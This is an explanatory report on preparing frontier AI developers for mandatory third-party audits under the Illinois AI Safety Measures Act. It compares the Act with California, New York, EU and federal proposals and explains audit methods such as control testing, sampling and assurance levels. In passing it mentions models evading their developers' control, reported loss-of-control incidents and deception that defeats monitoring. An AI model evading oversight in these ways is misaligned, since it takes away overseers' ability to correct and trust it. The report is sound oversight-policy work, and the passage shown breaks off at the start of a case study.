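# Preparing frontier AI developers for mandatory audits: evaluation records, consistent documentation and governance

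## What AI audits are and which laws require them

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI company's records and conduct against stated requirements, ending in a signed conclusion on whether the company met them. Financial auditors have long done this with company accounts. Illinois became the first American state to require audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028.

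The companies concerned are frontier developers, meaning those that train, or begin to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. Lawmakers use computation as a stand-in for a model's ability because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

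Lawmakers fear catastrophic risk from such models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere.

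### How an audit differs from a test and from a company's own report

Frontier developers already publish two kinds of document about these risks. A safety framework sets out the company's rules on which dangerous abilities it looks for, at what level of ability it must act, what protections it then applies, and who decides on release. The legal term is "frontier AI framework". A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its abilities, the tests the company ran and the risks the company found.

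Both documents depend on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help build a biological weapon, and to have a named committee review the results before release. Engineers carry out the evaluation by putting several hundred questions to the model and scoring the answers, which produces a result about the model. The company then publishes the score in the system card, which is a statement by the company about itself. An auditor determines whether the company kept its promise. She asks for the log of the test run, checks that the company tested the same version of the model that it later released, and looks for committee minutes dated before the release.

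A developer can pass an audit even if its model does badly on an evaluation, as long as the developer found the danger and acted as its framework required. A company that skipped half its own tests may still produce a harmless model, and only an audit would reveal the skipped tests.

Much of the confusion about the word "audit" arises because outsiders can also run evaluations. A developer may pay a specialist firm to test a model for two weeks before release. The firm learns a good deal about the model but very little about whether the developer follows its own rules during the rest of the year. Illinois treats outside evaluations and audits separately. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and the developer must also hire an auditor.

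### The Illinois Act

Illinois places some duties on every frontier developer, but only large frontier developers need a safety framework and an audit. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official summary reproduced in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From that day, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The company also pays a share of the state's administrative costs. The agency will publish a list of the developers that have filed, so from 2027 there should be an official record of who is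 covered. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same date for the whistleblower protections.

Several other duties have no later start date in the text, so they take effect with the Act. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model (a system card qualifies if it contains the required items). It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within a short deadline. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

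From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, and must retain an independent third party each year to audit its compliance.

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. For example, if a company already trains frontier models and its revenue first passes $500 million during 2028, it becomes large on 1 January 2029, because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. Its audit duty then begins on 1 April 2029. The text provides no similar grace period for the framework, which the company would owe from 1 January 2029.

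#### What the audit covers

The Illinois General Assembly's text calls for an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10 of the Act. That section covers the framework, the transparency reports, the regular summaries of risk from the company's internal use of its own models, the ban on misleading statements and the rules on redacting published documents. Incident reporting, the disclosure statement and the whistleblower protections are in other sections, so the audit doesn't cover them. Law firms disagree on the audit's scope. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it too narrowly, as limited to "the Act's framework requirements". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes it too broadly, as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations generally.

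An auditor will also have reason to examine how a developer handles incidents, because Section 10 requires the developer to comply with its framework, and the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Preparing only the framework for inspection is therefore not enough.

#### Penalties

A large frontier developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty that depends on severity. The maximum is $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. Violations include failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to have the audit done, failing to report a critical safety incident and breaking the developer's own safety framework. Because the framework's promises are enforceable, even if they look voluntary, company lawyers have a reason to keep them vague. A missing or false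 disclosure statement carries a separate penalty of $1,000 a day.

The Act lets only the state Attorney General, not private persons, sue for the larger penalties. The sums are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer at the threshold, and less for all the others. Publicity may matter more. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send it to the Attorney General, so an auditor who records a serious departure from the framework is in effect reporting it to the only official who can act on it.

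#### Who supported it and who did not

The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, with sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan. At the signing, its House sponsor, Representative Daniel Didech, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, and said governments had responded to those with safeguards instead of bans, the Daily Herald reported. His comparison is a good argument for regulating AI, but a weaker one for choosing an annual audit as the safeguard.

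Opposition came mainly from Washington, where the Trump administration strongly opposes any state law that regulates AI developers, as Levi and colleagues note. This dispute is more about who should make the rules than about audits themselves. Another concern is whether audits work. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

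### Laws with the same template and no audit

Illinois modeled much of its Act on two earlier statutes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both use the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, issue reports with new models and notify the state of serious incidents, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. Penalties reach $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York.

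Lawmakers in California and New York had considered requiring audits. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 included an annual third-party audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but amendments removed the requirement shortly before the final vote. New York's RAISE Act, as introduced in 2025, required large developers to retain an independent auditor every year. Legislators removed that clause before passing the bill in June, and the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December did not restore it. Illinois made the fourth attempt, and the first in which the audit requirement was not vetoed or removed.

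Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and considers them a de facto national standard, since a developer of advanced models will operate in all three states. New York's thresholds are less certain. Levi and colleagues report that New York sets a higher threshold of harm, 100 people instead of 50, and adds a condition of more than $100 million in computing costs. Both figures appear in the bill that New York passed in June 2025, but Hochul signed it on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. A developer near either threshold would therefore need to check the amended text rather than rely on a summary.

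California took a step toward building a supply of auditors in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes standards for third-party audits, which do not by themselves require developers to hire an auditor, although the headline suggests a mandate.

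### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American laws and requires more documentation. Any provider of a general-purpose model must document how it built and tested the model, keep that documentation current and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, one tenth of the American threshold. Providers of those models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, document and report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company,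 that maximum is far more than any penalty in the American laws.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how a provider can meet these duties. Signatories commit to writing a safety and security framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, and to sending both to the AI Office. They also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test each of these models, unless they can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or they have searched properly and found no qualified evaluator.

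This is close to an audit, but not quite one. The outside evaluators study the model, and nobody independent has to examine the company's whole conduct over a year against its framework and sign a conclusion. That checking falls to the AI Office, which can demand documents and appoint experts to evaluate a model, but decides for itself when to do so. The EU does mandate audits in another law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year.

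### What may replace or add to the Illinois audit

#### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the federal bill that bears most directly on Illinois. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces it to a broader draft, the Great American AI Act.

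The federal bill would sort the bigger developers into two tiers by revenue and AI development spending. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a "large" developer has gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, measured over 36 months. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. Illinois would not require a safety framework or an audit from a heavily funded laboratory with revenue of, say, $200 million, only the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer. The same laboratory could still fall into the federal "large" tier.

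Under the bill, large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent compliance audit, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also retain an independent verification organization, a federally licensed assessor with access to unredacted records at any time. Its task is harder than that of a compliance auditor, who checks whether the company followed the rules, because it would judge whether the company's measures are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It is hard to see how any assessor would quantify both, and the license rules would have to provide some method. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation per day.

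The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in this field, including third-party audits. Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois statutes as examples of laws the clause targets. If Congress passed the bill in this form, a federal audit would probably replace the Illinois one. Most of the preparation for the Illinois audit would still be useful, because both audits test a company every year against a framework it has published.

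The Illinois agency must also designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that are substantially equivalent to the state's requirements or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will comply with the federal rules instead, and a breach of those rules counts as a breach of the Illinois Act. Morrison Foerster notes that federal rules qualify only if they require independent third-party audits, a condition that the California and New York laws lack. A federal law that required only disclosure would therefore leave the Illinois audit requirement in force, unless that law expressly overrode it.

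In September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for third-party audits. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the independent verification model and promotes it to lawmakers, also welcomed the bill. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the earlier draft did too little against the dangers of advanced AI.

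LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill since it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that a cosponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee session on it in September, with new language on containing AI systems. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold both chambers, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight could follow.

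#### The ASSURE Act in California

California may add to the Illinois audit requirement before Congress replaces it. On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act, which would rewrite SB 53. Its distinctive feature is the embedded evaluator, an independent overseer whom the state would assign to a large developer. Illinois instead lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year despite rules against conflicts of interest.

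The bill would apply more broadly. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) defines large developers as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reads the text as lowering the computing threshold to 10^25 operations. Developers would have to assess models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release, and the state could issue emergency orders. Bauer-Kahan's office argues that the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents largely because companies chose to report them, and that it is unclear whether SB 53 required them to.

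Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sponsors the bill with the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project. The same sponsors support SB 27, which would make developers publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power, subject to independent verification. Mowshowitz, who endorses both bills, lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who have praised them, speaking for themselves and not their companies. He expects critics to say that such rules favor the big laboratories, and answers that the burdens fall on those same laboratories. Both bills are only days old. A California law passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit duty begins.

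The table gives the position on 8 December 2026.

| Law | Whom it covers | Dates and status | Duty to undergo an outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act (SB 315) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; framework and audit only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Signed 6 July 2026; in effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Yes, every year |
| California SB 53 | Same thresholds | In force since 1 January 2026 | None |
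| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds for computing and revenue | Signed December 2025; in effect 1 January 2027 | None; clause removed before passage |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | All general-purpose models; stricter duties where there is systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | None; signatories of the Code commit to outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
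| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Models above 10^26 operations; "large" tier from $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending, "very large" from $5 billion and $10 billion | Introduced 23 July 2026; in committee; lapses 3 January 2027 | Annual compliance audit for both tiers; continuing assessment by a licensed organization for the upper one |
| California ASSURE Act (AB 1) | Models above 10^25 operations; strongest duties above $100 million a year in frontier research spending | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Evaluators whom the state assigns to large developers |

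## What an auditor tests and reports

The Illinois Act specifies what an audit report must contain. For the audit itself, it requires only that the auditor follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

The closest American model for that work is *AT Section 601*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American public companies. The standard is for checking whether an organization has obeyed a law, contract or rule, financial or not. The auditor interprets the requirements, plans the audit, studies the organization's internal controls, tests evidence, considers what has happened since the audit period ended, and forms an opinion.

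### Criteria, scope and period

Some criteria come from Section 10 of the Act. For example, a developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and an auditor can check the dates. The developer writes most of the other criteria itself, because Section 10 requires it to comply with its own framework.

Some statements in a framework are too vague to serve as criteria. The PCAOB tells auditors to refuse a company's claim about its compliance if competent people using similar criteria would not ordinarily reach similar conclusions. Its example is a claim that internal control is "very effective". A promise to take biological risk seriously is too vague for the same reason. Where a requirement needs significant interpretation, the auditor may describe the company's interpretation in her report so that readers know which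 meaning she tested.

The audit's scope determines which models, teams and offices the auditor examines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor finds the flagship product well controlled but misses a riskier system elsewhere, such as an internal research model or a version fine-tuned for one customer. A framework under Illinois law must cover risks from internal use, so an audit of public products alone would be too narrow.

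The Act requires an audit every year but does not specify which months it must cover. This matters most in 2028, when the framework and audit duties begin on the same day. An auditor who reported that March might have only one release to examine. The company and the auditor will have to agree on the period in their contract, and a first report would be far more useful at the end of the year than in the spring.

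### Design and operation of controls

An internal control is a regular step a company takes to produce a required result or to catch a failure to produce it. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, requires auditors to test the design and operating effectiveness of the controls they select. A control is well designed if it would achieve its purpose when competent people with the right authority carry it out as prescribed. It operates effectively if such people actually carry it out that way.

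Suppose a developer requires its safety officer to approve each release, but any senior engineer can publish a model without that approval. The design is defective, even if no engineer has yet done so. Another company's design is sound because its software blocks every release until the safety officer approves it, but it fails in operation because she approves releases without opening the reports.

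Auditors usually test a control's design with a walkthrough, following one item through the whole process with the same documents and systems that staff use. At an AI developer, the item could be one model on its way from the end of training to release. Testing operating effectiveness takes more evidence, because the auditor has to know what happened over a period. The PCAOB ranks the ways of testing a control from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, reading records, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works.

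Safety frameworks call for a wider range of evidence than financial accounts do. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, sort it into four tiers:

- Structural evidence, such as organization charts and board minutes, describes how the company means to govern itself.
- Procedural evidence includes process documents, internal reports and approval emails.
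- Operational evidence comes from staff interviews, meetings and walkthroughs.
- Technical evidence includes system logs, evaluation results and access to the models.

A reviewer who sees only structural evidence will probably miss lapses in daily practice. Each additional tier of evidence makes the findings more reliable but raises the cost and the risk of leaks. Homewood and colleagues also warn that employees may censor themselves for fear of retaliation, or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record.

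### From a promise to a test

A hypothetical developer's framework contains the sentence "we test every model for biological-weapons risk before release". Before an auditor can check this, someone has to decide what counts as a model, a test and a release. The company may have promised more than it intended, since "every model" includes small models that fall outside the Act. The company and the auditor agree to read "model" as "frontier model", and the auditor records that interpretation in her report.

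| Stage | Hypothetical content |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Before the company deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, staff complete the biological evaluations named in the framework on the version that customers will receive, and the safety committee reviews the results. |
| Control | The release system blocks deployment until the committee's chair approves a report that identifies the tested version. |
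| Records | A complete list of deployments; evaluation logs with dates and version identifiers; committee minutes; the chair's approvals. |
| Test | For each deployment, match the version identifiers and put the dates in order. Rerun part of one evaluation. Try to deploy a dummy model without approval. |

The company deployed six models during the year, and five pass. According to the logs, business customers began using the other model on 1 June, but its biological evaluation did not finish until 3 June. The company replies that the customers had only a preview.

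The Act's definition of "deploy" covers making a model available to a third party for use, but excludes access given mainly for research, development or evaluation of the model. If the customers were doing ordinary work with the model, the company deployed it before finishing the test, and the auditor has found a deviation. She also has to find out how the model got past the release system, because that gap may still be open.

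### Checking everything or checking a sample

With six releases, an auditor can and should check them all. If she checked only three at random, she would have a 50% chance of missing a test skipped for one release.

Routine events are too numerous for that. A developer might log 4,000 requests a year for access to its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), each of which needs a manager's approval. An auditor draws a random sample. If a fraction p of all requests lacked approval, the chance that n sampled requests would all be in order is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5 percent and solving for p gives

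p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the highest plausible failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, when a sample contains no failures. For n = 25 it is about 11 percent, so 25 good approvals out of 25 are compatible with roughly 450 bad ones among the 4,000. Getting the bound below 5 percent takes a sample of 59 with no failures, and getting it below 1 percent takes 299. The formula assumes that the auditor chooses at random from a complete list, so the bound does not hold if the company picks the files or its list omits some requests.

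Random samples also usually miss rare events. If exactly one of the 4,000 approvals was improper, a sample of 25 has a 0.6 percent chance of including it, and one improper approval could let a thief steal the weights. Auditors therefore also select high-risk items to check. They also test the software that enforces the rule, because if it works, it applies the rule to every request.

### From findings to a conclusion

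The Illinois General Assembly did not define "substantially complied" or "material deviations", the two terms on which the auditor's conclusion depends. Auditors will probably borrow from existing practice. Under the PCAOB's compliance standard, the auditor decides whether a company complied "in all material respects" by weighing the nature of the requirement, the nature and frequency of the breaches, and the needs of the report's readers. A percentage alone cannot decide this. The late biological evaluation in the example affected one release in six, but most readers would want to know about it. They would care little if a transparency report left out one supported language for a day.

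Under *AS 2201*, the severity of a weakness in a control depends on how likely the control is to miss an error and how large the error could be, not on whether an error has occurred. A developer therefore could not excuse its late evaluation by pointing out that the model turned out to be harmless. Several small weaknesses can add up to a serious one, and a second control can make up for a weak one if it is precise enough to catch the same failure. An occasional lapse does not by itself make a control ineffective.

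The Illinois wording still leaves two problems. The report must address substantial compliance and material deviations separately, so an auditor could conceivably find both, and readers would have to work out what that meant. The penalty clause for breaking a framework also has no qualifier like "substantially", so a small lapse that the auditor considers immaterial could still be a violation. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor's report is expressly not a legal determination of compliance.

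The auditor must also give a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including how it designates and empowers the senior people responsible. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), auditors are likely to ask whether those people have enough authority and resources. The Act sets no threshold for passing, whereas in a financial audit a single material weakness prevents the auditor from calling the controls effective.

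The PCAOB's *Attestation Standard No. 1* already requires auditors of securities brokers and dealers to examine compliance and controls together. The auditors look for breaches of two financial rules at year end, and for material weaknesses in the related controls at year end and during the year.

### The signed report

An Illinois audit report must contain seven things:

1. A description of whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10.
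2. Any material deviations, with an explanation and the rationale for each, and recommendations for improving compliance.
3. The detailed assessment of internal controls.
4. A list of the people involved in the audit.
5. The auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts that those people have.
6. The method of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed.
7. The lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

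The developer then has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy.

An auditor who cannot see enough evidence may be unable to reach a conclusion. *AS 2201* requires her to withdraw or decline to give an opinion if the company restricts her work. Illinois has no explicit rule for this case, but a report without an opinion would hardly describe whether the developer complied, and a developer can be punished for failing to have the audit performed.

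#### Who may perform the audit

The Act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by working with outside specialists, as the PCAOB's compliance standard also allows. The auditor does not have to be an accountant or hold a license.

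Homewood and colleagues favor such combinations. They rate the four largest accounting firms high on compliance reviews and on handling sensitive information, but low on AI expertise. Firms that evaluate AI models have high AI expertise but no experience of compliance reviews. A joint team fills both gaps, but it costs more to set up and can make it unclear who is responsible for the result.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The Act does not define "financial interest", and it is unclear whether fees for other work count. A firm that earns several million dollars a year testing a developer's models and then bids for the audit would have a reason to please its client, and might have to judge its own tests. Homewood and colleagues advise companies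 to choose a reviewer that sells them no other services. Brundage and colleagues would add waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. The Illinois rules contain neither safeguard, which makes the fifth item of the report, on conflicts of interest, more important.

### Following the rules and having good rules

Homewood and colleagues separate compliance reviews, which assess whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. Illinois requires an audit of whether the developer follows its framework. The Act requires the framework to describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, for instance, but does not set the thresholds itself. A company could set one so high that no model reached it for years, follow its framework and receive a clean report.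 The auditor's recommendations also need only cover ways to ensure compliance.

There is a practical case for checking only whether a developer followed its own framework. An auditor can compare conduct with a written promise, but judging whether the framework is adequate requires an agreed level of acceptable risk, and none exists for frontier AI. The drawback is that a clean report may reassure people about a weak framework. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against industry best practice as well as their own policies. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the Illinois law real but modest accountability and urges other states to set substantive standards for frameworks. Until one of them does, readers of an audit report will also have to read the framework to judge whether it is adequate.

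### How deep an audit can go

Audits of the same promise can differ greatly in depth. Homewood and colleagues outline three approaches for voluntary reviews. In the minimalist approach, a large accounting firm reads structural documents and assesses the framework's sentences as written, and the company announces only that a review took place. A more ambitious annual review adds an AI evaluation firm, procedural records and staff interviews, and turns the main promises into a light set of controls. The comprehensive review uses all four tiers of evidence and a full set of controls. The company publishes a summary and delays certain releases until it complies in key areas.

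Illinois requires more public disclosure than the comprehensive version, because the public gets a redacted copy of the audit report itself. But the Act does not require a developer to delay a release because of an auditor's findings.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for rating how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They made the cost estimates themselves and call them very uncertain.

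| Level | Access the auditor needs | Time and cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Use of several versions of one system through its programming interface, with the option of switching off safety filters; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and test logs; computing records; decision records; interviews across departments | Months; about $1 million or more | Problems in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
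| 3, high | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any process or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs and hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

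The Act does not specify a level, but an auditor would struggle to write the report Illinois requires at level 1. The report must describe whether the developer did what it promised, and a level 1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect gaps between documents and practice. Level 2 fits much better because the auditor repeats some of the company's own evaluations and checks that the tested model is the one in use. This work requires access to the models. The Act grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" but does not mention models or interviews, so a developer that wants a credible report should offer model access and interviews in the contract.

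Accountants similarly distinguish a "review", which gives limited assurance, from an "examination", which gives reasonable assurance. The Center for Audit Quality (2022), which represents public company auditors, says an examination provides the same level of assurance as a financial audit. The word "audit" in the Act suggests that lawmakers wanted reasonable assurance. Even reasonable assurance has limits, because procedures that catch honest mistakes may fail when managers and staff work together to hide a breach.

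### Whether auditing standards exist

The trade association NetChoice opposed the bill because it thought auditors would have no standards to follow. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, told a House committee that "no such standards currently exist for frontier model safety". She said there was no defined method, no licensing of auditors and no body to oversee them, so companies would be penalized for failing to meet an impossible requirement. She asked lawmakers to remove the audit clause, or at least to study first whether such audits were feasible. In June 2026 NetChoice (2026) repeated the objection in a letter asking Governor Pritzker to veto the bill. CCIA (2026), another technology trade group, made much the same argument.

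The Act as enacted contains neither the ban on models posing "unreasonable catastrophic risk" nor the child safety provision that Bos criticized in her testimony. It also names the requirements and lists the contents of the report, so she was wrong to say that auditors would have nothing to assess.

Her objection is weak on method. The PCAOB's compliance standard dates from 2001, covers nonfinancial rules and explains how to plan, test and report. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* makes the same argument from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information. BABL AI sells AI audits and so has an interest in this conclusion, but anyone can read the standards. The Act's wording is slightly awkward because accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" for audits of financial statements, whereas compliance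 work falls under attestation standards. A developer would be wise to have its auditor name the standard being used.

Bos is on firmer ground about content. An auditor can learn from an attestation standard how to test a claim, but not what makes a biological evaluation sound. The AI-specific standards do not yet fill the gap:

- ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions and monitor performance, as the policy institute CEPA summarizes it. That overlaps with the internal controls in an Illinois audit, but it is a standard for managing AI in general.
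- ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets rules for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* stresses that it covers only that kind of audit, and that no comprehensive framework for AI assurance exists. ICAEW is a British accountancy body.
- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology was drafting a standard for testing and evaluating AI in 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models. The Forum, an association of leading developers, has also described its members' practices in a report on outside assessments, which is useful evidence of best practice but comes from the companies that auditors would examine.

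The lack of agreed content matters less for an adherence audit than Bos suggested, because the developer's own framework supplies most of the criteria. It would matter much more if a law required auditors to judge adequacy. Even so, two competent auditors could now do very different amounts of work under the same Illinois clause. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the state agency issue nonbinding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. Without that guidance, each developer and its auditor will have to agree on the standard, the level of assurance and the period themselves. Readers can judge those choices from the description of method in the published report.

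## Making the safety framework checkable and the documents consistent

Preparation for an Illinois audit starts with the safety framework, because the company writes it, the law makes it binding, and the auditor tests the company's conduct against it. If a sentence in the framework is vague, staff do not know what they have to do and the auditor does not know what to check. A developer can fix most of these sentences well before 2028, since this requires no new technology, only people with the authority to decide what the company meant.

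### The commitment register

A commitment register is a table with one row for each promise in the framework. Each row lists an owner, the event that triggers the duty, a deadline, the evidence that will show the company did the work, and the framework version that contains the promise. Illinois does not require a register, but without one the auditor will have to list the promises herself and may interpret them differently from the company.

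To build the register, someone goes through the framework sentence by sentence. Descriptions in the present tense are easier to miss than promises with "will" or "must", but an auditor can test them too. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses as its legal framework in California, describes model weights as encrypted in storage and in transit. OpenAI also lists "27/7/365 incident response capabilities" among its security measures, presumably meaning 24/7. A careful reading for the register would have caught this error.

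Some published commitments are much easier to check than others. OpenAI commits to recording material changes to its framework, with justifications, in a changelog "published within 30 days of the update". This is precise, although someone still has to decide which changes are material. OpenAI also says it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts in relevant domains", but it cannot break this commitment because "may" leaves it free to consult nobody.

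Anthropic also makes a vague commitment on the web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework. It promises to "use this page to inform the public of any developments" but gives no deadline and does not define a development.

The table lists all three as register rows. The trigger and deadline for framework changes come from OpenAI's text. The owners and most of the other entries are hypothetical examples of what each company would have to decide.

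| Field | Framework changes (OpenAI) | Outside experts (OpenAI) | Policy developments (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | General counsel | Head of preparedness | Head of policy |
| Trigger | A material update | Test results close to a new risk tier | A new version |
| Deadline | 30 days after the update | Before the release decision | The day the version takes effect |
| Evidence | Changelog; committee minutes; dated copy of the web page | The experts' report and the company's answer, or a signed note on why it consulted nobody | Text with the changes marked; dated copy of the web page |
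| Version | Published 28 May 2026 | Published 28 May 2026 | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 |

Anthropic does more in practice than it promises. The page lists versions of the policy with their effective dates and a "redline", a copy with the changes marked. A register row would make this a rule, so that it continues when staff change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has separate sections on selecting external reviewers, on their timing and access, and on the contents of their reviews, which give an auditor far more to check than OpenAI's use of "may".

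Company lawyers may worry that a detailed register creates new liabilities. An internal rule stricter than the framework's published wording does not automatically become part of the framework. But the auditor must assess internal controls, so she will notice if staff ignore the rule.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute under California's SB 53 depended on one row of a table in OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), dated 5 February, explained that the company lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached this threshold but could not rule it out.

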